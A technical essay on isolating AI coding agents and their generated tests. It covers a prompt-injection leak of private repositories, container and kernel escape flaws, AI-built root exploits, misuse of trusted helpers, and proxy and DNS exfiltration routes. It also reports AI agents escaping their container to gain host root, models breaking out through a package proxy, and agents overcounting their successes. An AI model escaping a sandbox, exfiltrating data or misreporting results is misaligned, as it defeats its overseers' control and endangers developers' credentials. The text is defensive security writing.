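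Reading can also cause harm if the agent has a permitted way to publish what it reads. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes a case that Noma Security discovered and named GitLost. An agent workflow replied to public issues with a comment and could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Hidden instructions in a public issue could induce the agent to put private data in its public comment. The agent needed no write token for this, because the workflow was supposed to post comments.

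Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributes the leak to a workflow with too many permissions and a guardrail that the researchers could talk their way around. Having a separate job perform the writes did not make the agent's broad read access safe. Limiting the agent to the repository it was working on would have kept the other repositories' data out of its reach. Filters that look for tokens are a poor substitute because they miss ordinary text copied from a private document.

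GitHub describes two protections that address this problem more directly. The first is a default policy in its October specification that restricts the flow of data from private repositories to public places, and the compiler's strict mode rejects workflows that opt out. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes the second, a filter that limits what the agent sees based on who wrote an item and how far the project's maintainers have vetted it. A commit that a maintainer has merged ranks above a pull request from an anonymous newcomer. Strict filtering would hide strangers' issues from the agent, so it doesn't suit an agent whose job is to answer them.

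The detection job is meant to catch what the fixed rules miss. It resembles the second key in Saltzer and Schroeder's lock, but their argument depends on no single deception being able to obtain both keys. By default, the same AI engine writes and checks the patch, so text that misleads it during writing may also mislead it during checking. A conventional scanner or a human reviewer makes different mistakes, so either is a better second check, although a tired reviewer may approve a plausible patch much as a tired developer approves a permission prompt.

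Maintainers can remove the human reviewer. GitHub offers an experimental output that merges pull requests once certain policy conditions are met, and another that approves workflow runs waiting for permission. Each is a single permitted write, but it can release code into places where the code has much more authority. The number of writes an agent may request is therefore a poor measure of the damage it can do.

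### The driver as the most valuable target

Once the sandbox contains nothing worth stealing, an attacker has more reason to target the driver, which holds the write token and has to read some data from the sandbox. Provos and colleagues faced the same problem with OpenSSH. An attacker who controlled the child process could send the monitor malformed requests to look for a programming error. They kept the number of valid requests small, checked each one strictly and recommended a careful audit of this interface. The monitor had about 900 lines of code.

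GitHub's counterpart is far larger. Besides writing to GitHub, it can update work items in the project-management services Jira, Linear and Azure DevOps. Each addition brings more code that handles text from the agent, often in a job that also has a credential. The write job itself performs the fixed checks on a request, so a flaw in the routine that cleans a comment would be in a program with write access.

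Two design choices limit the damage. First, a workflow enables only the writes its maintainer selects, and each write job should receive only the permissions for its own type. The date-fix workflow, for example, would have no Jira credential and could not delete issues. Second, GitHub avoids some hazards by moving work to the unprivileged side. An agent can supply the path of a text file to attach to an issue, but an unprivileged program reads the file and records its contents. The write job receives those contents and never opens a path the agent chose.

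These protections apply only to writes that go through the system. They don't cover jobs that maintainers add or write permissions that maintainers grant directly, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026). A maintainer who adds a job to deploy the application is writing part of a driver. If that job runs a command the agent supplied, it effectively gives the agent the deployment credentials.

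Where the driver runs matters as much as its size. GitHub's agent job relies on the virtual machine's kernel and container software to keep the agent away from the trusted containers. An attacker who took over that kernel could read the model token and tool credentials there, but not gain the write permissions, which belong to later jobs. A driver on a developer's laptop shares a kernel with the tests, so a kernel flaw exposes its token if the token is in memory or on disk during the test run. Fetching the token only after the tests have exited helps against ordinary theft, but not against code that has already taken over the kernel and can wait for the token. For packages that might carry such an attack, the driver and the tests need separate kernels.

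## How often isolation on a shared kernel fails

Hostile code in the date-fix tests can escape the bubblewrap sandbox if the sandbox is badly configured, if `bwrap` sets it up incorrectly, or if the kernel fails to enforce it. The code can also try to misuse a trusted program outside the sandbox, which is a separate problem. Docker containers fail in the same ways, except that runc sets them up instead of `bwrap`. Configuration mistakes are the easiest to exploit, because the kernel is only granting access that the configuration allows. Kernel flaws used to be the hardest, because each one took an expert a long investigation. That changed in 2026, which weakens the case for relying on a light sandbox alone.

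### Configuration mistakes

A container confines a program only as far as its settings do, and container engines will give a container almost complete control of the host if configured to. A privileged container keeps all of root's capabilities and can use the host's devices. A container that can connect to Docker's control socket has much the same power. A container with write access to a host directory can change anything in it, including files that programs on the host will later run. Whoever set these containers up assumed that running a program in a container was enough to confine it.

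The fix is to remove the extra access, preferably with a rule that applies to everyone. Kubernetes has such a rule, the "restricted" Pod Security Standard. It rejects pods (the units in which Kubernetes starts containers) that are privileged, share the host's namespaces or mount host directories. Podala Narasimha calls these the most direct paths from a compromised pod to the host, and recommends enforcing the standard wherever agents and their sandboxes run. The recommendation is based on an analysis of how attacks work, without measurements of how often these mistakes occur.

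A `bwrap` command can contain equivalent mistakes, such as a writable mount of the home directory or a visible `/run`, though the test command shown earlier avoids both.

Extra privileges can also let a process exploit a kernel flaw that it otherwise couldn't. XBOW, a company whose AI system searches for security flaws, found one in code that let virtual machines on IBM mainframes exchange data through shared memory. According to Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*, few people had examined this code, and a kernel redesign then made it run on ordinary PCs. Kernel developers fixed the flaw in July 2026. Exploiting it requires the capability to administer the whole machine's network, which many privileged containers have. The date-fix tests lack this capability because the developer who starts `bwrap` doesn't have it to pass on.

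### Flaws in the program that builds the sandbox

Three serious flaws in runc became public in November 2025. Each could let a container take control of the host (Sarai, 2025, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*). All three involve `/proc`, which contains information about processes and some files that control the whole machine. runc is supposed to keep containers from writing to those control files.

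To hide a sensitive file, runc mounts the empty device `/dev/null` over it. The first flaw was that runc took this device from the container's own file tree without checking that it was genuine. The second was the same missing check on the terminal device that runc mounts as the container's console. The third was in runc's writes to `/proc`, which apply the AppArmor or SELinux labels that determine the container's access rules. After a similar flaw in 2019, runc's developers had made it check that these writes went to a file in `/proc`, but not that they went to the right one. An attacker could therefore use the third flaw to switch off the protection that might have stopped the other two.

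An attacker needed some control over the container's mounts to exploit any of these flaws, for example through an untrusted image. A Dockerfile, the set of instructions for building an image, can also specify mounts. This matters for coding agents, which often edit a Dockerfile and then build an image from it.

The table adds two earlier runc flaws.

| Flaw | Assumption that failed | Repair | Does it affect a `bwrap` sandbox? |
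|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-5736 | A container cannot alter the host's copy of runc while runc is working inside it | runc works from a protected copy of itself | No. Root owns the installed `bwrap`, so an ordinary user's sandbox cannot change it |
| CVE-2024-21626 | runc has closed its file descriptors for host directories before the container's program starts | Close them, and check that the working directory is inside the container | Not this flaw, but `bwrap` passes on any descriptor that the driver leaves open |
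| CVE-2025-31133 | `/dev/null` in the container's file tree is the real empty device | Check the device before mounting it | No. `bwrap` takes the device from the host |
| CVE-2025-52565 | The container's terminal device is a real terminal | Check the device before mounting it | No, for the same reason |
| CVE-2025-52881 | A path in `/proc` leads to the file that runc means to write | Confine the path lookup and check which file it has reached | No. An ordinary user's `bwrap` has no right to change settings for the whole machine |

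None of the five is in bubblewrap's code, since `bwrap` doesn't use runc. Docker usually runs runc as root, so a mistake can give the container root's access, whereas `bwrap` run by an ordinary user can do only what that user can do. For containers, Sarai similarly recommends either using a user namespace that doesn't include the host's root user or running runc itself without root's powers. A driver should start `bwrap` from an ordinary account, because starting it as root removes the limit on what it can do.

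However, `bwrap` is open to the same kind of mistake. The flaw its maintainers fixed in August 2026 also came from following a path that untrusted files could redirect, and the fix in both programs makes the kernel confine the lookup to the sandbox's own file tree. A mistake in `bwrap` gives an attacker the developer's access instead of root's, but that limit offers little protection on a laptop, where the developer's account can already read the SSH key and change `~/.bashrc`.

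Sarai describes the runc flaws as very easy mistakes to make. Two other programs that build containers, crun and youki, appeared to have similar flaws. runc's developers had publicly discussed a possible attack like the third and were working on a thorough repair when others reported it. The final repair took more than 20 patches and an audit of every place where runc writes to a file. At first, the repaired runc also rejected some harmless containers because the stricter path lookup can fail on a busy machine, so the developers had to add more retries.

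Runtime flaws are at least quick to fix once they are found. runc's developers warned vendors privately on 16 October 2025 and published the details on 5 November. Ubuntu's update notice, *USN-7851-1* (2025), is dated 4 November, so a user who installs updates promptly would have had the fix before most attackers knew the details.

### Why user namespaces both help and hurt

LXC's developers, who make another container system, consider containers without a user namespace fundamentally insecure and do not treat escapes from them as security flaws. Bubblewrap also needs user namespaces to work without root privileges. But user namespaces make kernel flaws easier to reach.

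Much of the kernel's code for mounting filesystems, filtering packets and scheduling network traffic once accepted requests only from root. Its developers could assume that the caller already controlled the machine, so an attacker gained little from a bug there. User namespaces broke this assumption, because any process can now call this code with the capabilities it holds in its own namespace, and the code still runs in the host's kernel.

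*AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a recent example from the part of the kernel that schedules network traffic. The flaw is a use-after-free, meaning the kernel keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it for other purposes. An ordinary user could exploit it to become root, but only after creating a user namespace. Kernel developers have since fixed it.

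In a 2024 mailing-list exchange about user namespace capabilities, Biederman, who works on user namespaces, conceded that they make more of the kernel reachable, but thought it debatable how much more and how serious this is.

Data from Google's bug bounty give some idea of how often isolation fails. Google pays researchers for working exploits (programs that use a flaw to gain access) against the Linux kernel. Canonical, which develops Ubuntu, cites Google's finding that 44 per cent of the exploits needed unprivileged user namespaces. Google (2023) also found that 60 per cent of the past year's submissions used flaws in `io_uring`, a feature that lets programs hand the kernel batches of file and network requests. Google had paid about $1 million for those submissions, out of $1.8 million since the programme began, and it restricted `io_uring` in its own products. Its later rules offer an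 extra $20,000 for an exploit that works without user namespaces.

These percentages cover only the exploits that bounty hunters chose to submit, and researchers tend to work on whatever part of the kernel has recently yielded exploits. The share of all kernel flaws that depend on either feature may therefore differ. Still, the percentages suggest that blocking user namespaces would have stopped a large minority of real exploits and left more than half working.

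For the date-fix tests, much of the dilemma is resolved because `bwrap` uses its capabilities and gives them up before any generated code runs, and `--disable-userns` keeps the tests from regaining them. Code in the sandbox therefore has less access to this part of the kernel than an ordinary program on the same computer. Tests that cannot run with that option, such as those that start a web browser with its own sandbox, are a better fit for a virtual machine.

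A seccomp filter can likewise block `io_uring`, which few test suites need. The earlier test command has no seccomp filter, so the driver's author would have to add one.

### Ubuntu's restriction and the exception for bubblewrap

The remaining exposure comes from programs outside the sandbox, because a kernel that lets `bwrap` create user namespaces normally lets every other program create them too. Removing `bwrap` would not help, because a malicious user could write an equivalent tool, as bubblewrap's security document notes. The document therefore does not count `bwrap` as a boundary between the user and the operating system when it runs without root privileges.

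According to Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction*, turning user namespaces off for all ordinary users is useful only in an emergency, because it breaks desktop environments, container tools and other common software. Ubuntu 23.10 and 24.04 therefore introduced a per-program restriction, in which AppArmor checks whether a program has a profile (a set of access rules) that allows it to use user namespaces.

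`bwrap` had no such profile when Ubuntu 24.04 came out. It stopped with a "Permission denied" or "Operation not permitted" error, as *Ubuntu 24.04 and Bubblewrap* (2024) describes. The suggested remedy is a small file in `/etc/apparmor.d`, whose main part is:

```
profile bwrap /usr/bin/bwrap flags=(unconfined) {
  userns,
}
```

The word `userns` grants the permission, and `unconfined` means that AppArmor imposes no other limits. But `bwrap` exists to start other programs, so a malicious program could start itself through `bwrap` and get the access that AppArmor had denied it. *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default*, an entry in Ubuntu's bug tracker, gives this as the reason for planning no exception for `bwrap` or the similar command `unshare`.

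Ubuntu's other exceptions had the same weakness. The security company Qualys reported three ways around the restriction, and Ubuntu acknowledged that users can get around it through any program that has a broad exception and can run commands of their choice. BusyBox, a command shell on standard Ubuntu installations, was one such program. LXD, a container manager, turns the restriction off while running. Ubuntu does not class these as vulnerabilities, because a user who gets around the restriction has only the access that most other distributions allow by default. It recommends removing broad exceptions that nobody needs.

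A stricter AppArmor profile for `bwrap` avoids most of the problem. It lets `bwrap` create the namespace but prevents the programs that `bwrap` starts from holding capabilities in it. Tests normally don't need those capabilities. An early version of the profile interfered with Flatpak, so Ubuntu withdrew it for revision. Ubuntu recommends installing the profile by hand only for administrators who know AppArmor well.

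An exception for `bwrap` is worth making on a computer that runs generated code, because without one the developer has no light sandbox and may run the tests with no protection. Even the broad exception gives code inside the sandbox no extra access as long as the command includes `--disable-userns`. But it lets a malicious program outside the sandbox use `bwrap` to reach more of the kernel. That risk is a good reason to prefer the stricter profile and to avoid switching the restriction off for every program.

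### Experiments with kernel exploits

*A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security* (Lin et al., 2018) tested 88 typical exploits, chosen from a collection of 223, in containers with the default configuration. Fifty of the 88 (57 per cent) worked. Most of these did not lead to control of the host, but 11 broke the container's isolation and gained higher privileges.

Their data also show that capabilities, seccomp and access-control systems such as AppArmor did more to stop attempts to gain privileges than namespaces and cgroups did. The exploits are far too old to indicate today's success rate, but the comparison still applies. Namespaces hide the SSH key from a program that uses the kernel normally, but they do little to stop a program from exploiting the kernel's bugs. A `bwrap` sandbox without a seccomp filter lacks one of the defences that helped most in this study.

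Recent studies use AI models that write their own exploits instead of the fixed set. ExploitGym, published in 2026, tests whether models can turn known vulnerabilities in several kinds of software, including the Linux kernel, into working exploits. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 120. Common defences reduced the success rate but did not bring it close to zero. SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark from March 2026, showed that models could find and use weaknesses deliberately placed in containers, and models have improved considerably since then.

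Models can also find the flaws themselves. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had, on its own, found ways for an ordinary user to become root on Linux. OpenAI then tried this on a much larger scale. In October 2026 its security team ran an unreleased model against the latest Linux kernel, on machines with a standard desktop system. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), the work proceeded in stages:

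1. One group of agents selected the code that ordinary users can reach and that matters for security, about 7 per cent of the kernel.
2. A second group examined that code and reported 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours.
3. Other agents tried to trigger each bug in a virtual machine, and reproduced 1,724 of them in 30 hours.
4. Agents then attacked machines that had the distribution's usual protections switched on, and produced 1,169 working root exploits.
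5. After grouping the exploits that used the same flaw, OpenAI counted 948 separate vulnerabilities.

The run cost $1,213,430 at list prices, or about $1,280 per vulnerability. Two hacking contests, Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN, have historically paid $20,000 and $70,000 for one such exploit.

The agents' own reports were not always accurate. In an early run they claimed 200 successes, but reviewers found that in 20 of these the agents had become root through an unknown flaw other than the one assigned. The agents had still gained root in those cases, so the mistake affected only the count of flaws. OpenAI added an independent check for this.

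These exploits start from an ordinary user account, which has more access than the date-fix tests do. Some of the 948 flaws must therefore be out of reach from inside the tests' sandbox, but the totals don't show how many.

A smaller run by OpenAI comes closer to answering this. It used an adapted version of kernelCTF, the current form of Google's bounty, with a hardened kernel that exposes less code to attackers. The agents produced 21 root exploits in 112 hours, for $32,936. By early November 2026, Google had accepted 26 exploits of previously unknown flaws that year. Each of the agents' exploits cost about $1,570, not much more than on the desktop system. The two runs differed in size and method, so the costs are not strictly comparable, and kernelCTF's restrictions differ from bubblewrap's. Still, the agents produced many exploits even with less kernel code exposed.

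Few attackers have a model like OpenAI's, and OpenAI withheld the technical details. But an attacker who publishes a malicious package needs only one exploit, which then works on every unpatched computer that installs the package. Help Net Security quotes OpenAI's warning that an ordinary account on an outdated system is "functionally equivalent to root access for a well-resourced threat actor". OpenAI recommends adding layers, including gVisor and Firecracker.

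An attacker will usually exploit the kernel only if there is no easier route. If the tests can read the SSH key and reach the internet, the attacker doesn't need a kernel exploit. A well-configured light sandbox closes those routes, which makes the kernel one of the easiest that remain.

### More flaws and slow repairs

AI has also sped up the reporting of kernel flaws. Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* cites figures from kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman of about 500 vulnerabilities in version 6.9, about 1,200 in 7.0 and nearly 2,000 in 7.2. According to TechSpot, kernel maintainers received two or three security reports a week two years ago and now receive five to ten a day. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable".

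Many of these flaws are old. *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* (Whittaker, 2026) describes GhostLock, a flaw that the company Nebula Security found with an AI system. It is in the code for futexes, which let parts of a program wait for each other. The kernel continued as if it had removed every reference to a waiting task when it had not. The company's exploit gave an ordinary user root access in about five seconds and succeeded 97 per cent of the time. The flaw can also be used to escape from containers.

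GhostLock is a particular problem for light sandboxes because many programs need futexes. A seccomp filter that blocked futexes would break Python and most of what the date-fix tests use. The only practical defences are to update the kernel or use a different one.

An update has to pass through several hands. After kernel developers repair a flaw in the main source code, each distribution adapts the repair to the older kernels that it supports, and the user then installs the new kernel and usually restarts the computer. Delays occur at each stage:

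- When OpenAI finished its review, 10 days after the October run, kernel developers had repaired 61 of the 948 flaws in the main source code. Another 43 had patches in preparation, and 299 were under public discussion.
- In the same month, Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux still had no repair for a serious flaw in the kernel's network code, according to The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026). Anthropic had used the flaw to run commands as root on certain servers.
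- In 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a container-escape flaw from 2022 to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are using, as SC Media's *CISA adds Android and Linux kernel flaws to exploited vulnerabilities catalog* reports.

Public discussion of kernel flaws helps developers repair them, but it also helps attackers find them. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* dates the first public demonstration of one kernel flaw to 4 July 2026. On 19 July, AI agents in an OpenAI environment noticed that their host machine had the flaw, adapted the published exploit and gained root access outside their container, according to SecurityWeek. A machine updated monthly could easily have received no updates in those 15 days.

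That incident also shows that generated code may attack a kernel even when no malicious package is involved. The agents needed only a public exploit, because nobody had updated the kernel.

### Reading the vulnerability counts

The security company Depthfirst counted 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published in 2026 by about September, and concluded that containers are no longer a security boundary. Cybernews reports similar advice from other specialists, who recommend microVMs for untrusted code. Depthfirst sells AI-based security tools, and its total is weaker evidence about sandboxes than its size suggests.

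The kernel project gives a CVE number, the standard label for a publicly known vulnerability, to almost any bug fix that might affect security, because developers often can't tell at the time whether the bug is exploitable. A forum thread, *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release*, quotes this policy and cites a flaw that requires corrupted data on a disk. The date-fix tests cannot mount a disk, so that flaw doesn't endanger them. TechSpot adds that most of the numbered flaws are low priority or affect obsolete hardware and features. Maintainers removed a batch of old drivers in 2026, which eliminated dozens of flaws.

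The number of reported flaws can rise while the kernel becomes safer, because attackers can no longer use a repaired flaw on an updated machine. GhostLock was just as dangerous during the 15 years before any count included it. The reports show that the kernel contained far more undiscovered flaws than earlier totals implied, but not how many remain.

The risk to a particular sandbox depends on which flaws code inside it can reach, how many of those are exploitable, how long the machine stays unpatched and how often hostile code runs there. The published counts measure none of these. OpenAI's run measured exploitability for an ordinary account, so its 948 working exploits are much stronger evidence than the 5,976 numbered flaws.

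For a developer testing a small patch with familiar packages, a kernel exploit is still unlikely, and an updated kernel with `--disable-userns` and a seccomp filter is a reasonable defence. A service that installs whatever packages an agent chooses, thousands of times a day, will eventually run something hostile. Given the price of a kernel exploit in late 2026, its operators should assume that some of this code can exploit a shared kernel, and run the code on a separate kernel.

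## How trusted helpers outside the sandbox can be misused

Sandboxed code can do harm outside its sandbox without exploiting a kernel flaw if it can get a trusted program to act for it. The driver reads files and text that the sandbox produced. The sandbox may also need a proxy to download packages, or a service that supplies credentials. All of these helpers have access that the date-fix tests lack, so a mistake in one of them can give the tests access that the sandbox had removed.

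Norm Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article about a Fortran compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler kept statistics about its own use in a system directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there, including the company's billing records. Users could choose where the compiler put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The compiler overwrote the records, even though the user had no right to change them.

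The operating system applied its rules correctly. The problem arose because the compiler held both the user's authority and its own, and a file name doesn't indicate which to use. Hardy's remedy was for users to pass the compiler a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A user without access to the billing file could not have supplied such a reference to it. Hardy called these references capabilities. Linux uses the word differently, for units of root's power.

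The nearest equivalent in Linux is an open file descriptor. If the driver opens a log file itself and connects the tests' output to it, the tests never have to name a file. The risk begins when the driver accepts a path, a command or a destination from the sandbox and acts on it with its own privileges.

### Files that the sandbox leaves behind

The read-only test run leaves no files behind, but the agent needs write access to the project in the sandbox where it edits code. The developer, the developer's editor and perhaps the driver later work in the same directory, and many of their tools run programs that files in the project specify.

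Git is the most common example. A repository's `.git` directory contains hooks, which are programs that git runs at certain points, such as before a commit. Its configuration file can name other programs for git to run, for example to display differences or convert files. If hostile code could write to this directory, a later git command outside the sandbox might run a program of the attacker's choice, even if the command only shows the repository's status. Since 2022 git has refused by default to work in a repository that belongs to another user. That check doesn't help here because the sandbox runs under the developer's user ID, so the developer owns everything it creates.

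Build tools run commands specified by the project, so a driver that builds the application outside the sandbox gives the agent's code all of the driver's access. An editor can do the same less visibly. Some editors can start tasks when a folder opens, and some language servers, the programs that analyse code for an editor, run the project's build scripts to determine its structure. Anthropic lists language servers among the processes that Claude Code starts outside its shell sandbox.

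A coding agent's own settings can also start programs. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), an entry in the public list of security flaws, early versions of Claude Code's sandbox left one settings file unprotected if it did not exist at startup. Code in the sandbox could create the file and add hooks to it, which would run with the user's full access the next time Claude Code started. Version 2.1.2 fixed the flaw.

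The sandbox runtime still has a related gap on Linux, because it fixes its list of protected paths at launch. Anthropic says the list reliably covers the project's top directory, but that a shallow scan finds only some of the existing nested repositories. On macOS, the system applies the rules at each write, so they also protect repositories that the session creates later. Anthropic also tells users to install the runtime outside every directory that a session can write to, because one session could otherwise alter the program meant to confine the next.

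Hostile code can use symbolic links to exploit the driver even when the driver runs nothing from the project. Suppose the agent's sandbox has to leave a test report at `build/report.xml`, and hostile code puts a symbolic link there that points to a file in the developer's home directory. The link may lead nowhere inside the sandbox, but when the driver opens it outside, the kernel follows it with the driver's permissions. The driver could then copy a private file into the log it returns to the agent, or overwrite the developer's file if it writes to the report.

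Judge0, an open-source service that runs submitted programs for courses and coding contests, had two flaws of this kind in 2024. It wrote a script into the sandbox's directory and later changed the ownership of files there, both times assuming that the path still led to the sandbox's own file. A submitted program could replace the file with a link, causing Judge0 to use its own privileges on a file outside the sandbox. The ownership flaw also made it possible to bypass the first fix for the script flaw. A third flaw, in the default configuration, let submitted code contact internal services that only Judge0 should have been able to reach. Version 1.13.1 fixed all three. Judge0 ran submissions in a separate sandbox program, and none of the fixes required a kernel change.

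The `docker cp` command copies files between a container and the host. To stop links from leading back to the host, Docker used a helper with root's powers that made the container's file tree its own root directory before touching any files. In 2019, researchers found that this precaution had introduced a different flaw, CVE-2019-14271. The helper loaded some system libraries only after the switch, so it loaded the container's copies instead of the host's, and whoever controlled the container could supply the code in them. Docker fixed the flaw by loading the libraries before the switch.

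Docker made a similar mistake again, according to *CVE-2026-41567* in OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities. When a user copied a compressed archive into a container, Docker's main service could run the decompression program it found in the container, with the service's full privileges on the host. Docker Engine 29.5.1 fixed this.

A virtual machine doesn't remove the problem, because a helper outside it still has to copy files out. Wiz's *CVE-2026-17106* describes a flaw that Ron Masas of the security company Imperva reported in August 2026. Docker's library for unpacking archives could follow links out of the directory it was unpacking into and create or overwrite files elsewhere. The flaw affected Docker Engine and versions of Docker Sandboxes before 0.38.0, even though Docker Sandboxes runs each agent in a microVM.

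Docker's release notes for November 2026 list several more repairs to programs that run on the host:

- The command that copies files out of a sandbox now blocks links that lead to other places on the host.
- The command that signs an agent configuration no longer runs conversion programs named in git's settings.
- The command that collects diagnostic information writes to new files, so an existing link in the workspace cannot redirect it.
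- If the source of a saved mount now resolves to a different directory, the sandbox refuses to start with it.

The list shows how many places such mistakes can occur in. Even routine tasks like signing a file or collecting a log can affect security, because in each case a program with the developer's access handles a directory that the agent could change. The list doesn't show that Docker Sandboxes is unusually careless, since a vendor that looks for such mistakes will publish more of them.

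### Code that arrives in a pull request

GitHub Actions has a well-known version of this problem, where the untrusted files come from a stranger's pull request. When someone without write access proposes a change from their own copy of a repository, GitHub normally runs the project's tests with no secrets and a read-only token. This is safe, but a workflow with so little access cannot label the pull request or comment on it. GitHub therefore added a second trigger, `pull_request_target`, which runs a workflow from the project's own branch and can give it secrets and a write token.

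The trigger is safe as long as the workflow reads the pull request only as data. Some maintainers added steps that fetched the proposed code and ran its tests or installed its packages. They trusted the workflow because its text came from their own branch, but its test command ran a stranger's code, which could access the project's credentials.

GitHub recommends fixing this by splitting the work between two workflows. The first runs the proposed code without any secrets and saves the result. The second has the token, so it never runs the code and treats the saved result as untrusted. GitHub's agentic workflows and the date-fix driver follow the same pattern. If the driver ran `make package` in the scratch copy after the tests, it would break this pattern, because the patch may have changed the Makefile.

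### Services that the sandbox may contact

A network proxy opens connections from its own location in the network. If it runs on a company's server, it may be able to reach internal databases and administration pages that accept connections from that server without a password. Code in the sandbox can use the proxy to reach any of these destinations that the proxy does not refuse. Codex and recent versions of Claude Code reduce this risk by refusing names that resolve to local addresses unless the user has allowed them.

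The proxy can also have a flaw of its own. According to OpenAI (2026), the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the one network service open to them, an internal proxy for software packages. A package proxy is therefore worth isolating, because an attacker who takes it over gains much less if it can contact only the public package servers and nothing else on the internal network.

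A program in the sandbox may also be able to get around a hostname allowlist through a technique called domain fronting. It asks the proxy for an approved host, then names a different site inside the connection, which the proxy can't read because it is encrypted with the TLS protocol. Large hosting companies serve many customers' sites from the same machines, so the connection may reach a site that isn't on the list. Anthropic lists domain fronting as a limitation of Claude Code's proxy.

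To compare the two names, a proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which requires a certificate that programs in the sandbox trust. Decryption makes the check much stronger, but it also lets the proxy read every password and token that passes through it, which makes the proxy more valuable to an attacker. The proxy also needs rules about repositories or accounts to tell an upload to the developer's GitHub repository from an upload to a stranger's.

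A sandboxed program can also leak data through name lookups. Before a program connects to a host, it normally asks a DNS server for the host's numeric address. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) reports that Docker Sandboxes applied its allowlist to web traffic but forwarded lookups for any name to the host. A lookup can reach a server that belongs to the domain's owner, and the name can contain data, so a program can send data out without opening a connection to that domain. An allowlist therefore has to cover lookups too. The bubblewrap command for the date-fix tests avoids the issue because the tests have no route to a DNS server.

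### The Docker socket and the SSH agent

Docker is a clear example of a service with more power than the programs that use it. It normally runs as root, and a request to start a container can name any host directory to mount in it. A sandboxed program that can send requests to Docker's control socket can therefore read and change any file on the host. Read-only mounts in the program's own sandbox don't prevent this, because Docker creates the new container outside that sandbox.

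Developers nevertheless often need Docker, for example to start a test database. Docker's command-line program doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, and Anthropic's manual suggests adding `docker *` to the list of commands that run outside it. Docker then works, but any docker command that passes the permission rules has the same power over the host. A separate Docker service inside a virtual machine is safer, since it can expose only the host directories that the developer has shared with the virtual machine.

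Docker also lets administrators install authorization plugins, which inspect each request to the service and allow or refuse it. Such a plugin might permit new containers but reject host mounts. The Hacker News (2026) reports a flaw in how Docker Engine passed very large requests to these plugins. A plugin could receive a request without its body, so even a correctly written plugin could approve something it would have refused if it had received the full request. Docker had introduced the flaw while repairing a similar one from 2024, and fixed it in version 29.3.1.

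An SSH agent, which keeps private keys in memory and signs data with them on request, is a less obvious example. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, Docker Sandboxes forwards the developer's SSH agent into local sandboxes by default, although kits (packaged agent configurations) in the newest format get it only if they request it. Code in the sandbox can't copy a key, but it can ask for signatures, which may be enough to log in to any server that accepts the key and that the network policy allows, or to sign a commit in the developer's name. Keeping the key outside the sandbox prevents an attacker from using it after the sandbox has closed, but not while it is open.

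### The Docker Sandboxes credential flaw

Docker fixed a more direct failure on 30 November 2026. Docker promises that an agent in Docker Sandboxes never receives developers' real API keys, the secrets that identify them to services such as Anthropic's or GitHub's. As with Claude Code's masked credentials, a proxy on the host replaces a placeholder with the real key. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) reports that a third-party kit could still obtain a key.

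A kit states which services it needs and which domains should receive each key. Since September 2026, Docker Sandboxes had asked the developer to approve this list and had saved the answer. Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found that the proxy never used the saved domains. It checked only that the developer had once approved the service, then sent the key to the domains in the kit's current version. Whoever published an update to the kit could therefore redirect the key without the developer seeing a new prompt.

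The approval also outlasted the sandbox the developer had given it for. The log showed the connection as allowed but not that it had carried a key. By default, every sandbox on the computer can use the stored keys, so the key at risk was usually the one the developer used everywhere.

Thirteen built-in integrations shared the faulty code. Kennedy tested one of them with a dummy key, and nobody has reported an attack. An attacker would also need the developer to approve a kit once. Kennedy rated the flaw 6.9 out of 10 on the current severity scale, and Docker rated it 5.6. They disagreed about whether the score should include harm to the account that the stolen key opens. That harm matters most to a developer, because a stolen GitHub token usually allows changes to the developer's repositories regardless of what happens to the sandbox.

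According to PCQuest, version 0.55.0 enforces the approved destinations for API keys and for OAuth, a sign-in method that issues tokens instead of using a fixed key. Docker keeps separate lists of domains for the two and asks for approval again if a kit requests more. Upgrading doesn't protect a key that has already leaked, so anyone who used third-party kits on an affected version should replace the keys those kits could use.

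Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running AI agents, had a comparable problem in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* describes a helper in Amazon's Python library that installed packages in the sandbox. The helper built a shell command from the package names and rejected names containing certain characters. BeyondTrust, a security company, found that the list of forbidden characters was incomplete, so a name could contain a command. Amazon replaced the list with a stricter rule, BeyondTrust bypassed that rule too, and Amazon fixed the helper again in version 1.18.1.

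The Firecracker boundary around the sandbox held. But some customers had attached an AWS role to the sandbox, which gave code inside it temporary credentials for other Amazon services. Without a role, the same flaw would still have let an attacker run commands in the sandbox, which is built for untrusted code, but it wouldn't have exposed those credentials. BeyondTrust recommends attaching no role where the code doesn't need one.

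### How much access the helpers restore

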